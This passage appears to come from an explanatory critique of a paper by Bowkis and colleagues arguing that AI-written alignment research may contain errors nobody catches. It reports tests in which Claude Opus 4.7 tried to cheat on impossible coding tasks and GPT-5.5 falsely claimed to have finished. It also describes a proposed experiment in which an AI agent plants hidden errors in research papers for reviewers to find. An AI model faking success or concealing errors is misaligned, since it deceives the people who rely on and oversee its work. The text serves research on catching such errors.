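| Treating related evidence as independent gives false confidence | mathematical | the same reasoning as in the example above |
| Later research would not correct the errors in time | partly empirical | the possible cost of deploying an unsafe system |

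The evidence for the first premise is indirect. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, so a whole field can be wrong, but this doesn't show how often today's experts misjudge alignment research. The low agreement among safety researchers in the TASTE benchmark doesn't show it either, because people can disagree without making the same mistake.

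As evidence of AI errors, Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes fake success instead of reporting failure. But the testers could detect this because they knew that the tasks were impossible, so the figures provide little evidence about errors that nobody can detect. The paper also doesn't directly compare how many errors reviewers catch in AI-written and human-written research, although its conclusion about automation depends on that comparison.

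Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could fill both gaps. One kind uses tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, as in sandwiching. Another uses research finished after a model's training data ends, so the experimenters know the outcome but it isn't in the training data. In a third, an AI agent hides errors in a set of research papers, and reviewers with AI assistance try to find them. Reviewers could also assess human-written papers with known errors under the same conditions, which would show whether mistakes in AI research are harder to catch.
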